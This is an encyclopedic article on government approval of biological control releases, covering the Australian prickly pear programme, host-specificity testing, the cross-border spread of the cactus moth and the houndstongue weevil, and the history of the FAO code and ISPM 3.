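# Approval regimes for releasing biological control agents

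## What a biological control release is and why it needs permission

Biological control is the use of one living organism to suppress another that is considered a pest. In its classical form, researchers travel to the region a weed or insect pest came from, look for natural enemies that feed on it there, and release one or more of them in the country it has invaded. The released organism, usually an insect, a mite or a fungus, is called the agent, and the weed or pest is called the target. If the release works, the agent establishes a permanent population, spreads through the target's new range by itself and keeps the target at a lower density than before. This avoids the expense of paying for control again every season. Because an established agent cannot be recalled, Australia, New Zealand, the United States and several other countries require a formal government decision before a new agent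 can be released from quarantine.

### The prickly pear programme in Australia

The best-known success is the control of prickly pear in eastern Australia. Settlers brought these American cacti to the colony from 1788, at first to rear cochineal insects, the source of the red dye in British army coats. According to the Queensland Government's *The prickly pear story*, the plants covered 4 million hectares by 1900. By 1925 they covered about 25 million, and *Biological control of weeds in Australia*, a 2023 review by Cullen, Palmer and Sheppard, describes at least half of that land as completely useless. Landholders dug up the cactus and burned it, crushed it with rollers pulled by bullocks, and treated it with arsenic pentoxide, which worked but endangered nearby people and livestock. The Crown offered £5,000 for an effective remedy in 1901 and doubled the reward in 1907, but never had to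 pay it.

A travelling commission began looking overseas for the plant's natural enemies in 1912. Its most famous find was the moth *Cactoblastis cactorum*, from Argentina. An attempt to rear the larvae in Brisbane failed in 1914, but a second shipment in May 1925 succeeded. Staff distributed 10 million eggs in 1926 and 1927 and a further 2.2 billion by 1931, packed in paper quills that landholders pinned to the plants. The larvae tunnel through the fleshy pads, and rots enter through the wounds. Most of the original stands had collapsed by 1930–1932. The moths then ran short of food and their numbers crashed, which let the cactus grow back during 1933. The moths recovered, and from about 1935 both populations settled at a low level. According to the National Museum of Australia, 80 per cent of the infested land in Queensland and 50 to 60 per cent in New South Wales had been cleared by 1933.

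Specialists still disagree about which insect was mainly responsible for controlling the cactus. Hoffmann, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Biocontrol of a prickly pear cactus in South Africa*, drew on a long-term evaluation in the Kruger National Park to argue that it was cochineal insects, which the Australians had also released. Cullen and colleagues accept that cochineal matters more where the moth cannot complete two generations a year, and perhaps on very dry ground, but they consider the moth more important in most areas. They also point out that in the 1920s nobody had identified either insect as exceptional among the 19 species the programme released. Its staff could determine what an insect would eat far better than they could predict how effective it would be, and predicting effectiveness is still difficult.

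The safety question was also narrow then. The National Archives of Australia's *Waging war on the prickly pear* describes the task as finding an insect that would destroy the cactus and spare crops. Researchers in Australia did not consider native plants until the 1970s. Australia has no native cacti, so the omission did little harm there, but the Americas have many, and the moth has since reached North America.

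### From choosing a target to releasing an agent

Present-day programmes start by assessing the weed. The Centre for Invasive Species Solutions explains that governments in Australia first consider whether anyone makes significant use of the plant, wild or cultivated, since that could rule out biological control. A plant that one farmer considers a weed may feed another farmer's livestock or be a beekeeper's main source of nectar. Discovering such a conflict at this stage is much cheaper than discovering it after researchers have spent years on the project and an insect has passed its tests.

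Next, researchers survey the weed's home range. They collect the species that damage it, then search the surrounding plants, especially those in the same family, to see whether the same insects feed there too. They reject generalists at this stage. An insect that also eats close relatives of the weed may still be a candidate if, as CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, notes, none of those relatives grows in Australia. Whether an insect is safe therefore depends partly on the country of release. *Host Range and Impact of Dichrorampha aeratana* (Stutz, De Clerck-Floate and colleagues, 2021) gives an example involving oxeye daisy, a European plant that invades pastures on other continents. One root-feeding weevil attacked the ornamental Shasta daisy about as heavily as it attacked the weed. Researchers stopped work on the weevil for North America, where Shasta daisies are popular garden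 plants, but it remains a candidate for Australia, where the flower is less popular.

The remaining candidates travel under permit to a quarantine laboratory, where staff rear them free of disease and parasites. The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service's *Technical Advisory Group for Biological Control Agents of Weeds Manual* (2025) recommends starting a colony from a single, clearly defined collection site, because insects that look identical may belong to different species. In New Zealand, researchers tested gorse pod moths from one source but released moths from two sources with different host ranges, according to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* The harm appears to have been minor at most.

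After host-specificity testing, the researchers submit their results in an application, and a regulator decides whether to approve the release. If it does, they release the agent at chosen sites and check whether it breeds and survives through the year. They can then collect insects where the population thrives and move them to places it has not reached, which is called redistribution. The last step is post-release monitoring, meaning surveys of the agent's spread and its effects on the target and other species. The whole process takes a long time. The oxeye daisy programme for North America began in 2008, and Stutz and colleagues published their case for releasing a first insect in 2021.

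### Finding out what an agent will eat

An agent's host range is the set of species that it can feed on or infect and on which it can complete its life cycle. Host-specificity testing tries to find that set before release by offering the agent other species. APHIS distinguishes the physiological host range from the field host range. The physiological host range is every species the agent could survive on, and is fixed by its genes. The field host range is the smaller set it uses after release, which also depends on which plants it meets, in what season, and how it searches.

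Researchers cannot test every plant in a country, so most choose a sample using the centrifugal phylogenetic method, which the entomologist A. J. Wapshere published in 1974. It begins with the target weed's closest relatives and works outwards. In the American version, the list starts with varieties of the weed, then covers other species in its genus and other genera in its family, with a separate category for threatened and endangered members of that family. It then moves to other families in the same order, and finally to unrelated plants that share some of the weed's chemistry or structure. Researchers also add any plant on which the candidate, or a close relative of it, has been found feeding. The reasoning is that related plants tend to share the chemical and physical cues by which an insect recognises food, so an insect that refuses the weed's nearest relatives will probably refuse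 more distant ones.

Relatedness between plants does not always predict how much an insect will feed on them. *Feeding intensity of insect herbivores* describes experiments with *Ceutorhynchus cardariae*, a weevil whose possible hosts belong to separate branches of the plant family tree. Similarity in the plants' chemistry explained how much the weevil fed on them better than their relatedness did. In a case like this, a list based on ancestry alone could miss a plant at risk, although the paper treats the usual approach as generally sound.

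Researchers run two main kinds of test on the listed plants. In a no-choice test, they confine the agent with a single non-target plant, so it must feed on that plant or starve. In a choice test, they offer several plants together, normally including the target, and record where the insects feed and lay eggs. Stutz and colleagues used both on *Dichrorampha aeratana*, a moth whose larvae feed in the roots of oxeye daisy. They first placed five newly hatched larvae on each potted plant, covering 74 non-target species, and cut most of the plants open four to six months later. Larvae had developed, partly or completely, on 11 species. They then released egg-laying females into gauze cages, two metres square, that held a mixture of plants, and found larvae on five species. One of the 11 species was left out of the choice tests, so the drop to five slightly overstates the narrowing. In an open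 meadow, where the females could fly freely, only two non-target plants carried larvae, Shasta daisy and creeping daisy, both ornamentals. Finally, they tested whether the larvae harmed Shasta daisies and found no effect on the plants' weight or number of flowers.

A regulator who saw only the no-choice result might have rejected an insect that threatens very little. No-choice tests usually mislead in this direction. A starving larva eats plants it would otherwise ignore, and a researcher who places it on a plant by hand skips the mother's search, during which the insect would have rejected most plants. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* reports that the host range is wider in the laboratory than in the field in the vast majority of cases. Tests can also make a plant look safer than it is, for example if the colony has lost vigour over many generations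 indoors or the test plant is at the wrong stage of growth.

Choice tests come closer to natural conditions, but a preferred plant can hide the insect's willingness to use a less preferred one. Stutz and colleagues therefore ran separate trials with and without large numbers of Shasta daisies. The problem is most serious after a successful release, when the agent has eaten down its target and hungry insects arrive on other plants with nothing better nearby. Cages can also distort results, because the smells of neighbouring plants mingle in a confined space and a short-lived female that finds no proper host may lay her eggs on whatever is there. Open-field tests avoid the cage, but researchers can run them only where the insect already lives, and those countries often refuse to let them plant North American species outdoors in case the plants become weeds.

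APHIS calls it rare for an insect or mite to feed on only one plant species in no-choice tests, so most applications contain some non-target feeding that the applicant has to explain. The decision then depends on whether feeding in a cage test means harm to a wild population. Even this evidence was long missing for predators and parasitoids (insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it), which attack insects instead of plants. Routine testing of these agents is newer, and *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests* traces it to field evidence that some of them had harmed native species.

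### Effects on species that the agent never touches

Feeding tests check for direct non-target effects, in which the agent eats or infects a species other than its target. Indirect effects reach a species through other species. If birds have come to nest in an invasive shrub, an insect that kills the shrub takes away their nesting sites. An agent may also become so numerous that it feeds a larger population of predators, which then hunt native insects as well. Hopper (1998), in *Assessing and Improving the Safety of Introductions for Biological Control*, judged the available methods better suited to measuring direct effects than indirect ones. Indirect effects are hard to measure because they depend on a whole community of species, which cannot be reproduced in a quarantine laboratory.

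One kind of indirect risk is at least partly foreseeable. Stutz and colleagues warn that an agent that reaches high numbers without damaging the weed may affect other species indirectly. Such an agent can stay abundant indefinitely because it doesn't destroy its own food, as an effective agent does. Regulators therefore have a reason to ask about benefits even when their legal duty concerns only safety. Those benefits are not assured. Of the 196 agent species that have established on Australian weeds, Cullen and colleagues count 101 that achieved partial or complete control.

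### How a release differs from selling a pesticide

A government that licenses a pesticide can set a dose, limit which crops farmers use it on and withdraw it from sale. Some residues persist for decades, but a pesticide does not reproduce, so the quantity in the environment depends on how much people apply.

The number of living agents first released is a poor guide to how many there will eventually be. The National Museum of Australia's *'Pear' necessities* reports that 527 female cactus moths produced 100,506 eggs, and the next generation produced 2.5 million. Such growth continues until food, climate or enemies limit it. The agent also moves. A farmer can decide field by field whether to spray, but a neighbour who values the target plant cannot keep the insect off it. A permit condition that confines releases to one district restricts the permit holders but does not stop the insects from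 spreading beyond it.

A released agent may also evolve. APHIS attributes much of its confidence in host testing to the rigidity of insect behaviour. An insect finds and accepts food through a fixed series of steps, each triggered by a particular stimulus, and gives up if a stimulus is missing. But these responses are inherited, so selection could alter them if the population has enough genetic variation and its new environment favours a different diet. No quarantine test can run for the hundreds of generations that a released population may go through.

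Finally, a release is usually irreversible, because people usually cannot remove or contain a self-spreading population once it has established. The population's ability to sustain itself and spread makes the release hazardous, but it also provides most of the value, since people would have to buy and release the agent again every year if it died out after one season.

### Two possible errors and five questions

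A regulator can err by approving an agent that proves harmful, or by refusing or delaying one that would have done good. A harmful release has visible victims and can be traced to the regulator's approval, whereas people seldom blame the regulator when a refusal or delay lets a weed's existing damage continue. That damage can be large. On the figures above, prickly pear spread by an average of more than 800,000 hectares a year between 1900 and 1925. Cullen and colleagues put the present cost of weeds to Australia at about 7.1 billion Australian dollars a year, and the average return on the country's weed biological control at 23 dollars for every dollar spent. All three researchers have worked for agencies that run such programmes, so the estimate comes from interested parties, but even a much lower return would make long delays expensive. They report that approval takes an average of two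 years in Australia and five to ten in the United States.

The errors also differ because a regulator can reverse a refusal when better evidence arrives, but cannot reverse a release once the agent has established. This favours caution, though less than it may seem to, because a weed's spread can be just as permanent and the native plants it displaces may not return. Specialists disagree about how much caution the record of actual harm justifies.

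Anyone who designs an approval regime has to settle five questions, and countries have settled them differently.

1. Who must prove what? The burden of proof may lie with the applicant, who has to show that a release is safe, or with opponents, who have to show that it is dangerous. The standard matters as much as the side: no feeding at all on native plants is a far harder test to pass than no lasting damage to their populations.
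2. Who may object, and on what grounds? Scientists may dispute the host range. A beekeeper may accept every test result and still want to keep the weed.
3. How much should irreversibility count? A regime can treat it as one cost among several or as a reason to demand stronger evidence than for a chemical. Waiting has a price under either rule.
4. What does the releaser owe afterwards? Monitoring can reveal a mistake and improve the next decision, but it costs money after the programme has got what it wanted, and a discovery of harm may leave little that anyone can do.
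5. Whose consent counts when the agent can cross a border? American reviewers began an informal exchange of proposals with Canada in 1962 and were contacting Mexican officials by 1971, on the view that an introduction anywhere in North America concerns the whole continent. The neighbours could comment on a proposed release, which is a good deal less than being able to stop it.

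## The cactus moth and the houndstongue weevil: releases that crossed borders

When Australia released *Cactoblastis cactorum* against prickly pear, it had no native cacti and no neighbouring country close enough for the moth to reach by flying. Caribbean islands adopted the method in the 1950s, but their prickly pears were native plants that had spread over pasture after overgrazing thinned the grass, and islands under other governments lay a few miles away.

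### From Nevis to Florida

Nevis, then a British colony, received its first shipment of 100 larvae and 300 egg sticks (stacks of eggs that a female attaches to a cactus spine) on 4 April 1957. Surveys in 1959 and 1960 found the moth established, and Habeck, Bennett and Miller, in *Cactus Moth, Cactoblastis cactorum (Berg)*, describe the control of cactus that followed as rapid and spectacular. García Tudurí, Martorell and Medina Gaud (1971), in *Geographical Distribution and Host Plants of the Cactus Moth*, record that infested cactus pads went from Nevis to Antigua in January 1960 and to Montserrat that March. Grand Cayman received the moth in 1970.

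The moth also appeared on islands with no record of a release. It probably flew to St Kitts, which is four miles from Nevis. On St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, staff at the experiment station told García Tudurí and colleagues that somebody had introduced it, but there was no official record. An earlier paper suggested that an interested landowner was responsible. García Tudurí and colleagues thought it more likely that the moth had flown there, and pointed to Hawaii, where it spread from one island to the whole chain within about seven years of its release in 1950. The moth had reached Puerto Rico by 1963, and it later spread to Hispaniola, the Bahamas and Cuba. Entomologists found it in the Florida Keys in 1989.

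On Nevis, the moth attacked the common cactus *Opuntia triacantha* more than any other. The same species is rare in the Florida Keys, and Habeck and colleagues describe it as being on the threatened list. The people who wanted less of the plant lived in a different country from those who wanted more, whereas a conflict over a target usually sets a farmer against a beekeeper under one government, which can hear both.

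### Wind or nursery stock

How the moth crossed to Florida is still uncertain. Cuba lies about 150 kilometres from the Keys, and female moths flew only 2.2 kilometres on average in a laboratory flight mill. Wind can carry them much farther. In its first years in Texas, the moth spread faster than it could have by its own flight. *Local dispersal pathways during the invasion of the cactus moth, Cactoblastis cactorum* (Andraca-Gómez, Lombaert and colleagues, 2020) is among the papers that have considered hurricanes as a means of transport.

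The evidence for the plant trade is more direct. The larvae can feed on prickly pears shipped for sale as ornamentals, and the moth has been recorded at Miami's ports. Zimmermann, a South African specialist, and a colleague in Mexico find the evidence for the nursery trade convincing but accept that cyclones could have brought the moth.

Genetic studies have not settled how the moth reached Florida. Habeck and colleagues cite work that traces Florida's moths to Caribbean populations and indicates several separate introductions. But moths blown over from Cuba and moths shipped in potted cacti would both carry Caribbean genes, and with several introductions, both routes may have operated. The cactus trade seems the likelier route for at least one introduction, although a detection at a port shows that infested plants were arriving without establishing that any of them founded the wild population.

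How the moth arrived affects who is to blame. If traders brought it in, American plant inspection also failed. Either way, the moths descended from insects that people had deliberately released in the Caribbean.

### The advance towards Mexico

The moth spread from the Keys north to Charleston, South Carolina, and west along the Gulf of Mexico, reaching Louisiana by 2009. Martin and Campbell (2026), in *Cactus Moth*, report that it has attacked 75 per cent of the prickly pears in some places and that small plants are the most likely to die.

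Mexico has much more to lose than Florida. According to Habeck and colleagues, Mexicans harvest wild prickly pear on more than three million hectares and cultivate it or a close relative on another 250,000, for food, fodder and fuel. One estimate valued the commercial crop at more than 200 million US dollars in 2022. About 80 native species with the flat pads that the moth prefers also grow in the dry lands of Mexico and the United States.

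In 2006 and 2007, the moth reached Isla Mujeres and Isla Contoy, Mexican islands off the Yucatán peninsula. Crews eradicated both outbreaks by removing host plants, destroying egg sticks and infested pads, and releasing sterile males to disrupt mating. Researchers had developed these methods in the United States, where the methods only slowed the moth. Martin and Campbell attribute the better result in Mexico to a public awareness campaign, a willingness to spend enough money, and the small size of the outbreaks when people noticed them.

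Although Mexico had no part in the decision to release the moth on Nevis, it also helped to pay for work against it in the United States. It contributed at least 1.4 million dollars to a joint programme, and its staff helped to survey and suppress the moth in places such as Louisiana. The US Congress never appropriated funds for the effort. Cactus moth projects have received more than 5 million dollars since 2009 from an APHIS grant scheme, but the agency ended its regional containment programme in 2012, citing costs and the difficulty of working in coastal swamps.

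In July 2017 a user of the wildlife site iNaturalist recorded the moth at Alvin, Texas. APHIS pulled up infested cacti in four counties the following summer, but by 2020 the moth occupied about 20,800 square kilometres. In December 2024 UT Austin, whose field laboratory tracks the invasion, put the area at 7.3 million acres (about 29,500 square kilometres).

The moth's south-western spread has slowed a great deal. It advanced about 46 kilometres a year between 2017 and 2020, and researchers calculated that at this pace it would reach the Rio Grande Valley, on the Mexican border, in about seven years. It averaged 7.5 kilometres a year over the next three years, and advanced only 3 kilometres between 2022 and 2023. At the end of 2024 it was near Corpus Christi Bay and the towns of Goliad and Refugio. Martin and Campbell, who updated their account in September 2026, say it is still not spreading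 rapidly. Winter storms and drought killed both moths and cacti, and native wasps and flies that parasitise local cactus moths may be attacking this species too, though nobody has tested this. Farther south the cactus is denser and the winters are warmer, so the spread may speed up again.

The remaining plan is to release a second insect, a parasitic wasp, to control the moth. Between 2007 and 2011 American and Argentine scientists searched the moth's home range for its enemies. They rejected the most common parasitic wasp because it attacked too many species, and chose a relative, *Apanteles opuntiarum*, which in the field parasitizes only the cactus moth and one other South American moth. UT Austin expected to begin releasing it in 2025. Yet APHIS's *Stakeholder Consultation for Proposed Environmental Release of Novel Biological Control Agents* lists the petition as open for comment until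 10 October 2026, so the agency had not approved a release by that autumn. Delay is a problem because the wasp can probably live in a much smaller area than the moth can, according to climate models, and the Texas researchers want to release it while the moth is still inside that area.

### A weevil that Canada approved and the United States refused

Canada released the houndstongue weevil, *Mogulones crucifer*, in 1997, and neither the country nor the date is disputed. The weevil's larvae feed in the roots of houndstongue, a European weed of North American rangeland. Kafle, Schwarzländer and Eigenbrode (2015) report that the weevil has suppressed the weed in Canada, but that the United States never permitted its release and that APHIS declared it a plant pest in 2010 out of concern for threatened and endangered plants.

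Andreas and Schwarzlaender (2004), in *Seven years after its release in Canada*, attribute the difference between Canadian and US safety policies partly to the greater number of non-target species in the United States. Researchers tested 22 native North American relatives of houndstongue and found that nine clearly supported the weevil's development, although it generally attacked them less than it attacked the weed.

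The weevil crossed the border anyway. In *Houndstongue Root Weevil (Mogulones crucifer)*, Maggio reported in 2021 that it was living in Montana, where it was still unapproved and helping it spread was illegal. Houndstongue is now rare or absent at sites the weevil has occupied for several years. The weevil has also fed on native relatives of houndstongue in both countries, but Maggio describes this feeding as minor, sporadic and temporary so far. The main worry is still the plants on the federal endangered species list. That worry is reasonable even if most surveys look reassuring, because feeding that does nothing to a common plant could matter to one with a few small populations.

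American programmes have meanwhile pursued a related species, *Mogulones borraginis*. Agrilinks' *Endangered Weevil Recommended for Invasive Plant Management in the USA* reports that it has been recommended for release and that colonies are waiting in quarantine. The United States is paying to develop this weevil against houndstongue while another weevil, which it refused to approve, is already clearing the weed in Montana.

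Canada's regulator answered to Canadians, whose rangeland improved. Americans concerned about rare plants south of the border could comment through the two countries' exchange of proposals, which had run since 1962, but they had no vote on the release. The imbalance was far greater on Nevis, an island of 93 square kilometres, whose officials had no reason to weigh the interests of Mexican growers more than 2,000 kilometres away.

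Even if every regulator were careful, one approval could still put an insect into every country it can reach, while a refusal would bind only the country that refuses. The most permissive regulator in a region therefore decides for the whole region. If several regulators judge the same agent separately, and each sometimes makes a mistake, the chance that at least one wrongly approves it rises with the number of regulators.

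### What a neighbour could do in law

International law gave an injured neighbour a principle to cite but little means of enforcing it. The leading precedent is the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. Its final award, in 1941, declared that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal could decide the case only because both governments had agreed to arbitrate. A landowner acting alone would usually have had even less recourse, since a state is generally immune from suit in another country's courts.

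Martin and Campbell's history of the cactus moth mentions no claim for compensation. A government might not have tried because, although the harm in Florida is serious, it would have had to show which island the moths came from and answer the suggestion that American plant importers had carried them. For the weevil, Canada's release is the obvious source, but the damage recorded up to 2021 probably falls well short of serious injury.

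Winning a case might not have changed much either. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on a shared river without first giving the notice that its treaty with Argentina required. The court treated its own finding as sufficient redress, and the finished mill stayed open. A court order could have closed the mill but could not remove the moth from Texas, so any protection for a neighbour has to come before the release.

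### Consent or notice

That fact is the main argument for requiring a neighbour's consent. Objecting afterwards is useless, and a right to comment beforehand gives the approving country information but no reason to act on it. Telling officials on Nevis in 1957 that Mexico was full of prickly pear would not have solved their pasture problem or given them a stake in Mexico's farms. If Mexico had held a right to refuse, they would have had to bargain. Mexico could have asked for a different agent, help with mechanical clearing, or money set aside in case the moth arrived.

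Notice can also be very limited in practice. APHIS gives the public 30 days to comment on a proposed agent. It reviews the comments and may change the release in response, but it does not reply to them individually. A month is enough time for a neighbouring government to name the species it is worried about, but far too little to test whether the agent would attack them.

But a veto can be misused or misjudged, and the country that holds it may lose little by refusing. Like unilateral approval, a veto lets officials in one country make decisions for people in another to whom they are not accountable. If Washington had been able to block the weevil in 1997 and had done so, Canadian ranchers would have gone on living with houndstongue. On the evidence so far, the refusal would also have prevented a good deal of weed control to protect plants that have suffered little.

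It is also hard to say whose consent a country should need. St Kitts was an obvious neighbour of Nevis, but the moth also reached Texas 60 years later. Requiring consent from every country the moth might eventually reach would have given a veto to most governments around the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico. A veto also would not have stopped a landowner from moving infested pads, or a nursery from shipping infested plants without looking inside them.

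A narrower rule would require notice early enough for testing, make the applicant test the species that a neighbour names, and allow a veto only if one of those species proves to be at risk. This would have allowed a veto of the cactus moth, which eats many kinds of prickly pear. Whether it would have stopped the weevil depends on what "at risk" means. In tests, the weevil developed on nine native species, which would be enough for a veto if the standard were survival in the laboratory. If the neighbour had to show probable harm to a wild population, the release might well have gone ahead. Two countries that require consent would therefore need to settle what the neighbour must prove, or they could still disagree about almost every agent.

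## The FAO code of conduct and ISPM 3: the international rules

Governments have agreed on one set of international rules for moving biological control agents between countries and releasing them. Under the first version, from 1995, a government planning to import an agent should consult its neighbours and try to resolve any conflict with them. The current version, from 2005, only encourages the government to tell its neighbours about a planned release. Neither version lets a country stop a release in another country.

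### The convention behind the rules

The rules fall under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a 1951 treaty under which more than 180 parties cooperate to keep plant pests from spreading. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) provides its secretariat. Each party has a national plant protection organisation, and the parties together adopt International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures ("phytosanitary" means relating to plant health). ISPM 3, the third in the series, covers biological control.

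Article VII of the treaty gives each party one firm right, the "sovereign authority" to prohibit or restrict the movement of agents into its territory. IPPC's *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2016), a reprint of the 2005 standard, quotes the article. Mexico could use that power to refuse a parcel of cactus moths, but not to stop a release on Nevis.

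The standard creates no comparable right. It uses "should" for most duties, and "shall" appears only in the quotation from the treaty and in a footnote that preserves countries' obligations under other agreements. The drafters added that they did not intend to change anyone's obligations under the convention.

Trade law strengthens the standard somewhat. According to MAFF, Japan's agriculture ministry, members of the World Trade Organization must base their plant health measures on international standards where these exist. A government that blocks imports of an agent may therefore have to defend any departure from ISPM 3. But this duty concerns restrictions on trade, and approving a release too readily does not restrict trade, so the duty probably offers little help to a neighbouring country worried about the release.

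### From guidelines to a code, 1991–1995

In *天敵導入に関するFAOの国際規約草案* (1994), Hirose, Japan's delegate to the drafting meeting, dates the first warning that imported natural enemies could harm native ecosystems to 1983, when F. G. Howarth described species in Hawaii that such enemies had brought close to extinction. Howarth published cases from around the world in 1991. Hirose considered many of them weak because development had also altered the animals' habitat, but accepted that some native insects and snails on small ocean islands had died out or nearly so. A long court fight between Australian graziers and beekeepers over a pasture weed added to the demand for clearer rules.

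FAO called experts from 17 countries to Rome on 17–19 September 1991. They expected to discuss guidelines drafted by M. J. Way of Imperial College London, but on arrival they found a proposal to write a code of conduct instead, modelled on FAO's code for pesticides. The experts agreed, and Way's new draft added a section on observance. Hirose took this to mean that the code would bind governments more strongly than guidelines would.

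The 1991 draft was stricter in some respects than the code that followed. A government was to allow an import only if it served the public interest, and the importer had to submit a dossier supporting that claim. Import and release needed separate approvals. Every agent had to spend at least one generation in quarantine, which helps staff find diseases and parasites that arrived with it.

Regional plant protection bodies discussed the draft in El Salvador in May 1992, and governments commented in 1993. The FAO Conference, the organisation's assembly of member states, endorsed the final text in November 1995, and the secretariat published it as IPPC's *Code of Conduct for the Import and Release* (1996). The final text no longer included the public-interest condition. An import permit could now cover release as well, and authorities only had to "consider the necessity" of a generation in quarantine.

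The North American regional body had also wanted to define an exotic organism by ecosystem, so that moving an insect across a large country could count as an introduction. Under the final code, an organism is exotic only if it is not native to the country concerned.

The experts had also planned six technical guides, including one on host-specificity testing and one on risk assessment. Hirose reported that the meeting to write them had still not taken place by 1994. The code required host tests based on "recommended procedures" but, without the guides, gave no instructions for choosing the test species or interpreting partial feeding.

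### What changed in 2005

The code was due for review in 2001. An expert group revised it in December 2002, governments commented in 2004, and the convention's interim commission adopted the new version in April 2005. The title changed from "code of conduct" to "guidelines".

| Matter | IPPC, 1995 | IPPC, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Exotic agents that can reproduce | Adds sterile insects, pollinators and other beneficial organisms |
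| Evidence of host range | Importer "should" report laboratory tests or field observations | Importer "should" provide "available information", especially confirmed hosts |
| Risk analysis | Importer analyses the hazards and the authority assesses the dossier | Authority "should" carry out a pest risk analysis before import or release |
| Exporter's duties | "Should" meet the importing country's conditions and pack securely | "Is encouraged to" do the same |
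| Access to records | Authority "should" make them available where appropriate | Authority "may" make them available |
| Monitoring | Authority "should" encourage it | Authority "may" monitor |
| Emergency plans | Importer "should" describe procedures in the dossier | Importer "is encouraged to" supply existing plans, and the authority must develop or adopt its own |
| Neighbours | Authority "should" consult them before import | Authority is "encouraged to communicate details" before release |

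The main change in the burden of proof came in 2005, when the national authority became responsible for the risk analysis. Under the 1995 version, the importer had to identify the hazards, analyse them and propose ways to reduce them. The importer now supplies information for the authority's analysis. This makes the assessment more independent of the people who want the release, but it requires the authority to have staff who can do the analysis. Both versions let each country decide how much risk to accept, so neither sets a limit on how much an agent may feed on a native plant.

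The new analysis treats an agent as a potential pest, so it can use the convention's existing standards for analysing pests. This approach suits weed agents, which eat plants. It suits a parasitic wasp that kills native butterflies less well, because a plant health treaty does not directly cover butterflies. The 2005 text therefore adds that governments "should also consider" effects on species such as non-target invertebrates, and that the plant health authority may need to refer such risks to another agency. Referral may achieve nothing in a country where no other agency is responsible for those risks.

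Under the revised standard, the importer's information on the target may also include its possible benefits and any conflicting interests, so the file can record from the start, for example, that beekeepers use a weed. But the standard doesn't give beekeepers a right to a hearing. It also excludes engineered organisms, to which the 1995 code could have applied "if required". Governments have instead dealt with gene drives (engineered elements that can spread through wild populations) under the Convention on Biological Diversity.

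The provisions for the period after release are weak in both versions. Neither specifies how long monitoring should last or who should pay for it. The word "may" gives a government no new power, since it could always monitor its own releases. If an agent causes unexpected harm, the authority should consider emergency action and inform those affected. That could help if staff discover the problem while the agent still occupies only a few sites. Neither version has a separate rule for agents that nobody can remove, although the 1995 code defined classical biological control by the agent's permanent establishment.

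### From consulting neighbours to informing them

Under the 1995 code, the authority was to consult neighbouring countries in the same "ecoarea" (an area with similar wildlife and climate) before import, "to clarify and resolve any potential conflicts of interest". At that stage a neighbour could still ask for tests on its own rare plants. Under the 2005 wording, an authority can wait until testing is over before sending its neighbours details of the release. It may also send the details to the regional plant protection organisation.

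The drafting history printed with the standard does not explain the change. One possible reason is that the revision kept closer to the convention, which mainly concerns what each country lets into its own territory. The need for agreement may also have contributed. MAFF notes that the parties make every effort to decide by consensus, which gives governments that dislike a demanding clause a good chance of softening it.

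Even with the stronger wording, the code named nobody to decide a dispute that neighbouring countries could not resolve. The code was already in place when Canada released the houndstongue weevil that the United States refused.

Participants in an FAO meeting on a beetle pest of coconut palms went further, concluding that, in the spirit of ISPM 3, neighbouring countries in the same ecological zone should carry out the risk assessment jointly. A neighbour would then help choose the test species and judge the results, though each government could still make its own decision.

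### How far countries have used the rules

The main evidence on uptake comes from Kairo, Cock and Quinlan, who examined 104 introductions of natural enemies in 42 countries and territories after 1996. Importers had prepared a dossier or an environmental assessment for at least 75 of them. Five went ahead without a dossier, and the researchers could not establish what procedure the country had used for another 22.

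These figures show that dossiers were common, but not that the code was the reason, because the study has no comparable count from before the code. The researchers also had an interest in the result. All three had links to CAB International, an organisation that works on biological control, and the regional centre where Kairo worked reviewed the draft revision in 2003.

They also sent a questionnaire to 25 developing countries that had introduced agents since 1996 but had little earlier experience of running such projects, and 17 replied. Of these, 82 per cent knew of the code and 76 per cent followed it at least partly. The code had made introductions more rigorous according to 46 per cent, and 27 per cent said it had made them take longer. Fewer than 7 per cent said it had made them more difficult, while 20 per cent thought it had made them easier. With so few replies, one country can change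 a figure by about six percentage points. Countries with no responsible authority may have had nobody to answer the questionnaire, so the survey probably understates how many countries had no procedure.

Even among those that replied, 47 per cent had no quarantine facility, and 41 per cent named a lack of technical capacity as their main constraint. Many countries had nobody competent to review a dossier. The dossiers contained little about what to do if a release went wrong, and many releases had no adequate follow-up for lack of money. Kairo and colleagues also listed the lack of technical guidelines among the constraints that most urgently needed attention, about a decade after the Rome meeting had planned such guidelines.

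Countries also faced obstacles other than poverty. Hirose wrote in 1994 that Japan could not comply with the draft code because its plant protection law covered only organisms that harm useful plants. Anyone could import and release insect-eating insects without an official check, provided they did not sell them. NAPPO, the North American regional body, acknowledges that its member countries have never fully implemented a standard for commercial agents that it first approved in 2006.

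The code was most useful to countries that had no law of their own. They could copy a working procedure from it: name a responsible authority, require a dossier before the first import, and record what people release and where. Kairo and colleagues argue that earlier guidance was scarce and lacked international authority, which seems fair even without a survey from before 1995. Barratt, Cullen and colleagues still found, in *Legal Issues Surrounding Importation of Natural Enemies*, that national laws varied considerably. Two authorities can reach different decisions on the same dossier because each applies its own law and its own view of acceptable risk.

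It is also hard to say which countries have no procedure today. Under the 1995 code, authorities were to monitor observance and report progress to FAO's Director-General. The 2005 version has no such provision and refers only to reporting obligations under the convention, for example when an agent turns out to behave as a pest.

### The revision that began in 2026

In the two decades after 2005, the convention's parties made only editorial corrections to ISPM 3. The IPPC's official listing, *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2025), still includes an unofficial Vietnamese translation of the 1995 code, which the 2005 version replaced.

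The European and Mediterranean regional body, which has its own standard for releases, then proposed a full revision. In March 2026 the parties added the revision to their work programme with the highest priority, according to IPPC's *Report of the Twentieth session of the Commission on Phytosanitary Measures* (2026). From July to September, governments could comment on a draft specification, which contains the instructions for the experts who will write the new text. The 2005 version remains in force until the parties adopt a replacement. The last revision took five years from the first committee decision to adoption.

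That draft specification, IPPC's *Revision of ISPM 3* (2026), describes the current standard as "out of date" and inconsistently applied. It notes, for example, that many countries demand a certificate from a government veterinary officer before they accept insects for biological control, although the World Organisation for Animal Health has explained that its insect standards cover only bees and carriers of animal disease.

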